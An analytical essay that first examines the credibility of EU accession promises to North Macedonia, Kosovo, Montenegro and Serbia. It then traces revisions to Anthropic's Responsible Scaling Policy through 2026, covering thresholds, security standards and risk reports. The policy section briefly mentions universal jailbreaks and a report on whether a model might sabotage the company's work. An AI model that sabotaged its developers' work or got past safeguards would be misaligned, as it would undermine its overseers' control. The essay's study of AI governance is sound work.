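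All of these numbers are based on the Commission's reports, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also measure a country's total progress rather than its current effort. A government can stop reforming and keep a good score for years, because parliament rarely repeals laws it has passed. CEP's *Assessing the 2025 Enlargement Package* (2026) found no overall advance in North Macedonia's accession in 2025 and classed the country as stagnating, along with Bosnia-Herzegovina and Kosovo.

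### After each refusal

Democracy in North Macedonia declined during the Greek veto. Nikola Gruevski, prime minister from 2006 to 2016, concentrated power, and CEU IDEE argues that the veto fuelled illiberal rule. Freedom House's democracy ratings for the country worsened over most of this period. In 2015 the opposition released recordings that pointed to mass illegal wiretapping, and for two years the Commission recommended opening talks only on condition of a political settlement and urgent reforms. The ratings began to recover after the Social Democrats took office in 2017, while the Greek veto was still in place.

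The French refusal immediately led the prime minister, Zoran Zaev, to call an early election, which his party narrowly won in July 2020. Reform and democracy did not obviously collapse. Freedom House's ratings continued to improve slightly, and the European Commission's *North Macedonia Report 2021* (2021) attributed the decision to open talks to the country's progress and the conditions it had met.

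The public reacted more sharply in 2022, when the EU offered a way forward. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, describes an unexpected turn in public opinion after Bulgaria lifted its veto, with critics calling the EU "unfair, arrogant and a promoter of blackmail". Yet the European Parliament reports that support for membership has risen by almost 10 percent since 2024, to 71 percent.

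Those findings are compatible, because people can want a reward and doubt that they will get it. Support for membership reflects how much people value the reward (R in the decision rule), whereas repeated refusals should mostly make them less confident of receiving it (p). The Parliament says the postponements gave politicians and citizens a negative view of the country's prospects. Polls that measure only support for joining will miss much of this pessimism.

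North Macedonia's reforms since 2022 have been uneven. The European Parliament calls progress measurable but slow, and finds it mainly outside the courts, rights and democratic institutions. In its 2026 report, the Commission noted some progress in the judiciary but none against corruption. The clearest change is that the country has become less willing to take politically difficult steps for the EU. Its parliament amended the constitution in 2019 to satisfy Greece, but since 2022 it has not done the same for Bulgaria.

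### Kosovo's visas

The EU made Kosovo a smaller promise of visa-free travel for stays of up to 90 days in any 180-day period. The European Commission opened talks in January 2012 and presented a roadmap that June. Its *Update on the implementation of the remaining benchmarks* (2018) counts 95 benchmarks, covering documents, borders and migration, public order and fundamental rights.

In May 2016 the Commission proposed lifting the visa requirement, on the understanding that Kosovo would meet two remaining benchmarks before the Council and the Parliament adopted the proposal. Kosovo had to ratify a border agreement with Montenegro and strengthen its record of investigations and final rulings in corruption and organised crime cases.

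Anyone could check whether Kosovo had ratified the border agreement. Its parliament did so in March 2018, after more than two years of domestic argument, and Kosovo was responsible for that delay. The other benchmark didn't specify how many cases or convictions would be enough. By June 2018 the authorities had selected 42 serious cases and filed indictments in 33. Eight had reached a final ruling, with convictions in five and acquittals in three. The nine people convicted included a mayor, a prosecutor and a former president of the Constitutional Court, but the courts had not yet ordered any final confiscation of assets.

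The Commission judged this sufficient and confirmed on 18 July 2018 that Kosovo had met every benchmark. Some member states, including France and the Netherlands, withheld their approval because they were worried about migration and crime. Kosovo's citizens could not travel without visas until 1 January 2024, almost five and a half years later.

The Commission kept its word. It had promised only to propose visa-free travel once Kosovo met the requirements, and it made the proposal two years early. The Parliament backed the proposal in 2018, but the member states in the Council also had to agree. The same Commission report called a stable migration and security environment an "underlying condition" of the whole process, so a doubtful government could cite that condition however many benchmarks Kosovo had met.

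By 2018 Kosovo had little left to bargain with, because it could hardly undo the border agreement and its new passports and police procedures were already in use. The EU did eventually grant visa-free travel, so other countries had no reason to conclude that such promises are worthless. But they could reasonably add several years to their estimates of how long a reward takes to arrive after the Commission confirms that the conditions have been met.

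### Broken promises or weak institutions?

Many observers blame the EU for the slow pace of reform in North Macedonia. CEP writes that vetoes delayed the start of talks for over 14 years and that, without a continuous impetus, the country was slow to deliver credible reforms. The Institut Jacques Delors' *North Macedonia’s EU path* (2025) warns that leaders could turn to consolidating power at home if the prospect of progress fades. On this view, politicians who cannot show voters any result from Brussels have little reason to confront judges, party donors or their own officials.

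The opposing view starts with North Macedonia's domestic problems. Bulgaria did not prevent the authorities in Skopje from prosecuting corruption, and the same CEP study lists a lack of sustained reform and administrative capacity as a separate problem from the vetoes. The European Parliament blames political polarisation for delaying reforms and appointments, and says the deadlock over the constitution does not excuse delays to other reforms that would benefit citizens anyway.

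Defenders of the member states add that some of the objections were reasonable. A government that will share a budget, a court system and open borders with a new member is entitled to ask whether the EU can absorb it, or whether a handful of convictions is enough of a record against organised crime. This defence is stronger for France, and for the doubters over Kosovo, than for Greece and Bulgaria, whose issues Bruegel describes as historical and unrelated to reforms under the acquis. The Parliament says that questions of identity should not influence accession at all.

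The order of events rules out the simplest version of each account. If refusals alone determined effort, the country should not have restored democracy eight years into the Greek veto and settled with Greece a year later. A purely domestic account has trouble with the sequence from 2018 onwards, in which a government made a very politically damaging concession, faced two further vetoes and then lost office to a party that demands guarantees first. But voters in 2024 had other grievances, including corruption, and VMRO-DPMNE had opposed the name change from the beginning. It might have refused the amendment even if talks had opened on time. Gruevski took office three years before the Commission first recommended talks, so his government might also have become more authoritarian without any veto.

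Other candidates offer a partial check. Albania also faced the French refusal, and because the EU paired it with North Macedonia, the Bulgarian veto held it back too, until 2022. After the EU separated the two in 2024, Albania opened one cluster after another, and it now aims to finish its talks by the end of 2027. This fits the view that a reachable reward encourages reform, and suggests that a delay of a few years need not do lasting harm. Serbia's record counts against that view. According to Bruegel, its reform record resembled Montenegro's in 2020 but has since stalled or even reversed, amid democratic backsliding and without any dispute like the one over the Macedonian constitution.

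The evidence therefore supports the claim that broken promises stop some kinds of reform, but not all. North Macedonia continued much of the technical work through several refusals, as the decision rule would predict for a country that had already put in most of the effort. It stopped offering the difficult, hard-to-reverse political concession, where doubt about receiving the reward matters most. Nobody can know how far it would have got if talks had opened in 2009.

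Turkey is the extreme case. European Newsroom's *Ukraine must accelerate reforms to meet EU accession target* notes that Turkey's talks with the EU opened in 2005 and have stalled over democracy and the rule of law. Merkel and Sarkozy publicly doubted Turkish membership well before the mass arrests that followed the attempted coup of 2016, so the promise had lost credibility before the worst of the decline. But a government that wants to jail its opponents would have to give up too much to meet the EU's political conditions, even if it fully believed in the reward. In Turkey, both the doubt and the sacrifice required have grown for so long that we can no longer use the order of events to separate their effects.

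## Montenegro: smaller rewards paid sooner

Montenegro began accession talks in 2012 and is now closer to membership than any other candidate, but most of that progress is recent. It had provisionally closed 16 of its 33 negotiating chapters by the end of June 2026, and it closed nine more between mid-July and 19 November. Over the same years, the EU tried to make its offer believable again by dividing the path to membership into smaller stages with more specific conditions and, from 2024, by offering money for individual reforms.

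### Benchmarks and clusters

An EU candidate can face benchmarks at three points in a negotiating chapter. It may have to meet an opening benchmark, such as adopting a strategy or a first law, before talks on the chapter start. Closing benchmarks set out what it must have in force before talks can end. The chapters on courts, fundamental rights and policing also have interim benchmarks between the two. Marović and Barbullushi (2026) explain in *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link* that since 2012 the EU has made progress in those chapters a condition for progress in all the others.

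In 2020 the EU grouped the chapters into six clusters and began opening each cluster as a whole, which leaves fewer opportunities for a veto. With the 1 percent chance of objection assumed earlier, a candidate that needed 33 separate votes instead of six would win them all only about once in 8,000 attempts. But the EU still closes chapters individually and by unanimity.

The newer rules also let the EU halt talks or reopen closed chapters if a country backslides, so a candidate risks losing what it has already gained.

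In 2024, Montenegro became the first candidate to receive an Interim Benchmark Assessment Report. In this report, the EU judges midway through membership talks whether a country has done enough on courts and rights to start closing other chapters. Marović and Barbullushi doubt that it changes behaviour much. The EU mainly checks whether laws, institutions and an early record exist, and the main penalty for failing is delay, which puts little pressure on a government that doesn't mind waiting.

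### One reform step, from claim to payment

The Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, which the EU adopted in 2023, offers €6 billion in grants and cheap loans for 2024 to 2027. Montenegro can receive up to €383.5 million for completing about 130 reform steps, each worth a set amount. The government reports twice a year on what it has done, and the Commission then has 90 days to check the claims and decide which steps to pay for. Montenegro received €26.8 million in advance, and the Commission deducts a matching share from each later payment.

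One step was to give the prosecutors who handle organised crime and high-level corruption access to the databases of thirteen institutions, up from nine. Institut Alternativa's *Reform Agenda* (2025) values this step at €2.1 million. In its first report, the government called the step complete. The Commission disagreed and withheld the money because the prosecutors still had no direct access to companies' invoice records, central bank data on debts and blocked accounts, or historical land records.

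By the second report, the prosecutors had the invoice records, and the government had downgraded its own claim to "partially completed". The Commission acknowledged the progress but still did not count the step as done. A country usually has another 12 to 24 months to earn money that the Commission has withheld. The deadline for this step was the end of June 2026. That month, the Centre for Civic Education wrote in *Montenegro Risks Losing Funds and Its Reform Credibility* that it was unclear whether the remaining databases would be connected in time.

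The full first payment covered 14 steps worth about €29 million, and the government claimed to have completed ten. According to the Centre for Civic Education's *Slow reforms cost Montenegro both EU money and credibility* (2025), the Commission accepted seven, worth about €11 million, and paid €10.2 million after a deduction. The second payment was only €8.1 million. Over the two periods, Montenegro earned about 38 percent of the money on offer.

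Later payments were much larger. The Brussels Times' *EU backs Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia with €338m for reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission released €44.2 million in May 2026 and €80.8 million on 4 December, bringing the total to €170.1 million. For the December payment, the government had claimed 34 of 41 steps and expected €97.3 million by the end of October, according to Dan's *Crna Gora na putu ka novoj uplati iz EU* (2026). The payment came about five weeks later than expected and was €16.5 million smaller. The deduction for the advance explains at most about €7 million of the gap, so the Commission probably rejected some of the claimed steps again.

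### What the payments change

Cutting the wait in the earlier worked example from five years to six months would raise the expected value of the reward from 53 to 85. Small payments also ease the time-inconsistency problem, because neither side has much at stake in any one exchange. If the Commission had cheated on the database step, Montenegro would have lost €2.1 million and learned not to trust the next offer, instead of finding this out after a decade of reform.

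A hostile neighbour also has less power over this reward than over accession, because the Commission itself decides whether to release the money. North Macedonia, for example, has received €212.8 million while Bulgaria blocks its accession talks.

Attaching a payment to each step has not ended arguments about whether a country has complied. Among the first 25 steps, Institut Alternativa counted 13 that the government said it had fully or partly completed but the European Commission found had not been achieved. But the Commission publishes an assessment of each country's conditions with its payment decisions, as it did with *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.05.2026 approving the release of funds* (2026). Outsiders can compare the government's claims with the Commission's findings, which is how the Montenegrin groups found the discrepancies.

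The payments work less well where a reform is politically difficult. One step, worth about €4.6 million, required a constitutional amendment on the independence of judges and prosecutors, which parliament would have had to approve twice by a two-thirds majority. The government withdrew its first draft in February 2026, and its second got no further than committee. By June the Centre for Civic Education considered the end-of-month deadline impossible to meet. Federalna's *Crna Gora ispunila 83 posto reformskih obaveza* (2026) reports that government and opposition began a process of constitutional change only in July, after the EU had mediated. A few million euros was never likely to win the votes of opposition parties, because they have little to gain from a payment into a budget their opponents control.

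The programme is also short. Countries must complete their last steps by 31 August 2027, and Marović and Barbullushi argue that the EU's leverage will fade just as the remaining reforms become hardest. Until then the EU can move unspent money from slow reformers to faster ones. In November 2026 the Commission proposed 13 additional steps for Montenegro, worth €57 million, according to Portal Analitika's *Gorčević* (2026). The New Union Post's *EU's Growth Plan to reallocate tens of millions by mid-2027* (2026) reports increases of 15 percent for Montenegro and Albania and 10 percent for North Macedonia. Reallocation makes the threat more believable, because the countries that would receive the money have an interest in the EU carrying it out.

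### The talks in late 2026

When the Commission published its yearly report on 4 November 2026, Montenegro had provisionally closed 21 chapters. It closed two more, on free movement of goods and food safety, two days later, and another two, on taxation and regional policy, on 19 November. That brought the total to 25 of 33, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) counts ten chapters still to finish instead of eight, probably because it includes two that the EU leaves until the end of every negotiation. The article also puts the talks slightly behind the Commission's schedule.

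Montenegro wants to close every chapter by the end of the year. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, called this realistic and said that, according to the Commission's roadmap, the country had met all the closing benchmarks. The Council approved conclusions on the financial terms of accession in October, and the EU is drafting the accession treaty. None of the closures is final until the two sides agree on the whole package.

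The Commission has also offered one-year roadmaps to Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine. Moldova and Ukraine are at a much earlier stage and still opening negotiating clusters. A one-year schedule gives a government a nearby goal and makes delays on either side easier to see. It also leaves the membership date open, which, according to Steunenberg and Dimitrova, keeps candidates working on reforms. Montenegro will soon have a date, since an accession treaty normally names one. If the pattern of 2004 holds, its reforms are most likely to slow down after that.

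### Why Montenegro sped up

Clearer conditions cannot explain the timing on their own. The EU introduced the stricter benchmarks in 2012, and Montenegro made slow progress under them for years. According to Tzifakis and Vasdoka's *A Strategic–Relational Approach to European Union Enlargement*, the country opened 17 chapters between 2015 and 2022 while the Commission's reports described reform as at a standstill. The rules may still explain why the closures came so close together. Under the 2020 method, the EU would not close other chapters until Montenegro had passed its midway assessment, so some chapters closed in 2026 may have been nearly ready earlier. The number of closed chapters is therefore a poor measure of how fast the country was reforming.

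The Growth Plan gives a better indication, because the Commission checks each step separately. It accepted 12 of the first 25 steps. *Mali i Zi shkëlqen në zbatimin e Planit të Rritjes* (24 ore, 2026) reports that Montenegro had met 63 of 67 by late November 2026. The money was on offer throughout, so it can't fully explain the improvement. Some reforms may have needed more time than the first deadlines allowed, but membership had also come closer. In *Montenegro Receives Pre-financing from the EU Growth Plan*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the minister for European affairs described reform and infrastructure investment as the country's ticket into the EU in 2028.

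Membership came closer largely because of the war in Ukraine. Byrne calls enlargement "a geopolitical necessity". In *Report on EU´s enlargement & neighbourhood policy toolbox*, Schimmelfennig and Kakhishvili divide enlargement into a fast phase up to 2004, a slow one from 2005 to 2021, and a geopolitical one since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Four countries became candidates within two years of the invasion, although democracy in the candidate countries and politics inside the EU had changed little.

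But the war changed the EU's interests across the whole region, and Serbia has still stalled. The most plausible explanation combines three factors. The war made the promise of membership more credible, Montenegro could take advantage because it had already opened every chapter and passed the midway assessment, and its population of little more than 600,000 makes it cheap to admit.

Schimmelfennig and Kakhishvili describe a trade-off between admitting countries quickly and insisting on conditions that take years to meet. An EU that badly wants a success has a reason to judge Montenegro leniently, and the Commission still assesses whether the conditions have been met. The December payment is some evidence that it is still checking. But the Commission can withhold a few million euros with little political consequence, whereas refusing to close a chapter in the final weeks of 2026 would disrupt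 the whole timetable.

### Serbia and reversed conditionality

Candidates can also set conditions for the EU. Tzifakis and Vasdoka use the term "reversed conditionality" to describe how leaders in the Western Balkans link their cooperation on security to concessions over accession. Their main example is Aleksandar Vučić, Serbia's president, whose party has governed since 2012. Vučić has offered to help prevent crises in Kosovo and Bosnia and has avoided siding fully with Russia. In return, he expects the EU to keep accession on track and overlook the decline of Serbian democracy.

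Vučić rarely states the threat openly. Serbia signed a free trade agreement with the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union in 2019 despite EU warnings, and it has refused to impose sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. But it has been careful not to go too far. It voted for five of six UN General Assembly resolutions against Russia in 2022 and 2023 and has reportedly sold large quantities of ammunition that reached Ukraine through other countries.

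The EU opened 22 chapters with Serbia between 2015 and 2022, although the Commission kept reporting that reforms had stalled. In 2021 the Commission found "limited progress" on the rule of law, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, "It is amazing to see the progress." Freedom House downgraded Serbia from a semi-consolidated democracy to a hybrid regime during Vučić's time in power.

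Tzifakis and Vasdoka stress that the EU never lowered its requirements for membership. But it gave Serbia interim rewards and praise, and let the talks continue indefinitely without penalty. Serbia was therefore about as likely to get its interim rewards without reform as with it, so p − q in the decision rule was close to zero. The threat to refuse membership remained credible, but membership was the reward that mattered least to the government, because it was far away and many Serbs did not want it. In a 2025 poll, only 39 percent said they would vote to join.

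Similar pressure from Albania failed. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, suggested in 2015 and again in 2017 that Albania and Kosovo might unite if the EU kept them out. The Commission called the first remark an "unacceptable provocation" and made no concession. Serbia's threat was easier to believe because Russia welcomed closer ties and 78 percent of Serbs wanted a foreign policy oriented toward both the West and Russia. The EU could also give way to Serbia without committing itself to much, because negotiations could continue indefinitely.

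The damage to the threat may be reversible. The EU also opened chapters with Montenegro during years of little reform, and Montenegro later began to meet most of its conditions. The Growth Plan lets the EU penalise a lack of reform without ruling out a country's membership. The Commission paid other countries in May and December 2026, but not Serbia. But Vučić knows that the EU still has a strong interest in keeping Serbia away from Russia.

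### Safeguards after accession

On 16 November 2026 von der Leyen said the Commission was proposing "stronger post-accession safeguards" to make new members keep their commitments, including those on the rule of law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement gains momentum as ‘finish line’ in sight for Montenegro talks* (2026). Hungary and Poland had shown that the EU loses its strongest threat once a country joins, and the safeguards address that problem.

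Marović and Barbullushi find that monitoring new members achieved little unless money or some other benefit depended on the result. Bulgaria and Romania faced real pressure when the EU suspended funds in 2008 and 2009, and again when member states linked the end of monitoring to joining the Schengen area of passport-free travel. Croatia's accession treaty allowed the EU to keep monitoring it after signature and to postpone its entry, and that threat led Croatia to make late reforms against corruption. After Croatia joined in 2013, reforms that unlocked EU money continued, while those on media independence and prosecutors slowed or stopped.

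One proposal is to write safeguards into accession treaties. A new member would gain access to some funds and policies in stages, and could lose part of that access if its courts or other key institutions lost their independence. The treaty would name objective triggers, and a qualified majority of member states could act on them, so one sympathetic government could not block a penalty as it can under Article 7. New members would keep full voting rights. Restricting the safeguards to a narrow core makes sense, because the serious problems with the 2004 entrants involved courts and democratic checks.

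Such a clause is a small burden for a government that intends to keep its courts independent. It may make the promise of membership more credible, because a member state with doubts has less reason to refuse a country that it can still penalise later. But a candidate could fairly say that the EU had changed the terms, since older members joined without the clause. Montenegro has done too much work to walk away over a new clause, so the EU may be tempted to add one late in the talks. Albania, Moldova and Ukraine have more left to do, and they will be watching what the EU adds to Montenegro's treaty.

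## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, including five times in 2026. In the first version, the company promised to pause if safeguards fell behind the models. The current version has no general duty to pause, only narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's response is some evidence of whether its thresholds still affect its conduct.

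### The 2023 design

The first version defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level matched a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards a model at that level would need against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what much stronger models would require. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

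In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that requiring safeguards before launch would push its own staff to build them, and that rivals would copy the policy. It also hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected the highest levels to require protections that no company could build alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The promise to pause at those levels therefore always carried a large risk of a long pause, since that help might never come.

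The early testing rules were precise. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months and leave a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and failed to design the tests in one domain around the buffer. It had also replaced a test specified in the policy without amending the policy first. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

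Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months, replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates and stopped prescribing particular tests. The reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer, but Anthropic was loosening several rules it had already failed to follow.

The same version put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether the case succeeded. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the case succeeded or the stronger safeguards were ready.

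### The security standard of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers the theft of model weights. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic could now meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use later that month.

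Anthropic called this a minor revision. Under Zhu's test it is material, because it narrows the scope of the commitment, but not silent, because Anthropic recorded and explained it. The company argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said these people were more likely to gain access to such a model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

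That is a reasonable argument, though an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people access to an unguarded model. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had already clarified in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered and could have made the same argument then. Because it waited until the standard was about to apply, outsiders could not tell whether a better analysis of the threat or an approaching deadline had prompted the change.

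### When tests can no longer rule a danger out

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were below the threshold, although it had not shown that they had crossed it.

The difficulty is that tests become less useful over time. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It gives the model a quick test of biological knowledge. A model with that ability would pass 99 percent of the time, and a model without it only 10 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.3 percent, and Anthropic can release it with some confidence.

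A few generations later, even a model that can't coach anyone through the practical work has enough biology knowledge to pass the test 90 percent of the time. When the new model passes, the estimated probability that it has crossed the threshold rises only from 20 percent to about 22 percent. The threshold is the same as before, but passing the test is now almost no evidence that a model has crossed it.

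Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence on biological risk but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such trials finish. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do so.

Under the old rules, Anthropic could tolerate uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold as long as the safeguards were affordable. It says it put the ASL-3 measures in place at reasonable cost, so it lost little by assuming a model needed them. Uncertainty was harder to handle at the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that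 the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work. The report partly overlapped with the argument about misaligned goals that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, which argued that the model posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and counted one missing response as a "no". It also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on better evidence that appeared after the model's release.

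### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause duty

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had grown less interested in regulating AI, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For the last, it cited the research institute RAND, which had described its top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent.

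Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

For each threshold, a table in the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations for AI that automates research, developers would have to make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal the model. They would also have to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that it had not acquired dangerous goals in training. Anthropic itself promises ambitious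 security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and published reports on all of these. It writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic sets itself dated goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A goal like this is much more specific than the undefined ASL-4 was. But if Anthropic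 misses a goal, the policy requires it only to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report.

These reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, are the other main replacement for the duty to pause. Each must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and from Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway.

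The two remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Both concern models the policy calls "highly capable", meaning those that have crossed the automated-research threshold.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
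- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their level of protection.

A third provision promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but no delay.

In a close race, several companies are likely to approach the threshold at about the same time, and at least one may have weak safeguards. Neither duty to delay would then apply. Whether Anthropic's promise takes effect now depends partly on matters outside the bargain, as with the EU's early condition about its own capacity to absorb new members.

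Version 3.0 also reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to establish that a model was safely below a threshold, but now the automated-research threshold counts as met only once Anthropic determines that it has been. Ambiguous test results, which led to more safeguards under the old wording, now lead to no additional ones until the company makes that determination.

### The dispute over whether the policy was binding

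Critics object that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause just as it might have begun to matter. A promise to stop is easy to make while models are weak, and it earns trust because people expect the company to keep it when stopping is hard. Some critics also say that Anthropic staff had told them the policy was binding. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but the public text gave them good reason to believe the policy was binding. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

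Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to keep its commitments.

Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy and did so openly, as its defenders say. But this does little for the policy's credibility, because the exception applies when pausing would be hardest. A company that will pause only if its rivals also hold back has made a different and smaller promise than many readers thought. The current rules also let Anthropic publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so anyone relying on a commitment may get no advance notice of a change.

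The new policy could still be safer than the old one. If Anthropic is right that its absence would leave AI development to less careful companies, an unconditional pause might do harm. That depends on whether rivals would continue as before and how much one company's pause would influence governments. Anthropic never tested either, because it rewrote the rule before it had to pause.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change or ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, though he would like labs to honour it. He also expects labs to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold, regardless of the policy's wording. On his account, thresholds add little to the company's judgment at the time, which is roughly what the 2023 policy was meant to prevent.

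### One threshold through the versions

The threshold for AI research changed substantially while keeping a similar name. Its forerunner in version 1.0 covered models able to replicate and adapt on their own, and reaching it automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 downgraded that earlier threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added a separate threshold for AI research.

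| Version | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Models can "significantly advance AI development" | No training or deployment without the required safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level AI research, and causing "dramatic acceleration" in scaling | The same, with requirements set for each level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Company plans, Risk Reports, some outside review, and the competitor commitments |
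| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic can "observe or expect" twice the progress it would expect without AI's help, or models could replace all its researchers | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The pace must also be twice the fastest sustained progress seen without AI's help | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic's leadership has judged whether a model has reached the threshold since at least version 2.0. Before Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, its policy let the company rule it out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models have since far exceeded that level, and the company now has to estimate how fast an entire field would be moving without AI.

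The wording of version 3.0 could be read to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is easier, because twice the input rarely gives twice the output. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) ruled out the productivity reading and gave an example. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models improve ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would improve them about 81-fold, since the gains multiply.

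Anthropic said on its website that this clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the threshold. Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach by settling on the stricter measure of acceleration. But by adding the word "expect", it also allowed itself to declare the threshold met before the results came in.

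Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and is still current, made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a case in which AI tools maintain the pace of progress when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. This could have counted as a doubling under Version 3.1 but does not under Version 3.4, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress need not lead there. For the same reason, the new text requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while the old one required only that it "could" follow.

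The reasoning is sound, but in the terms used here Anthropic lowered the condition, because its duties now start at a more advanced stage. Its next Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week after the change.

Other changes in 2026 strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to cover those about as harmful as COVID-19, where version 3.0 had required far more damage. But to meet the threshold, a model now has to be able to replace the rare experts a weapons programme would need, where before it only had to help significantly. Version 3.4 cut the group of employees who must see the unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.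 That weakens an internal check, because the policy relies on staff to object if the public version hides too much.

### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding two "plausible". METR, which had read the private report, calculated that one set of the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

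METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The public report did not convey how close this judgment was.

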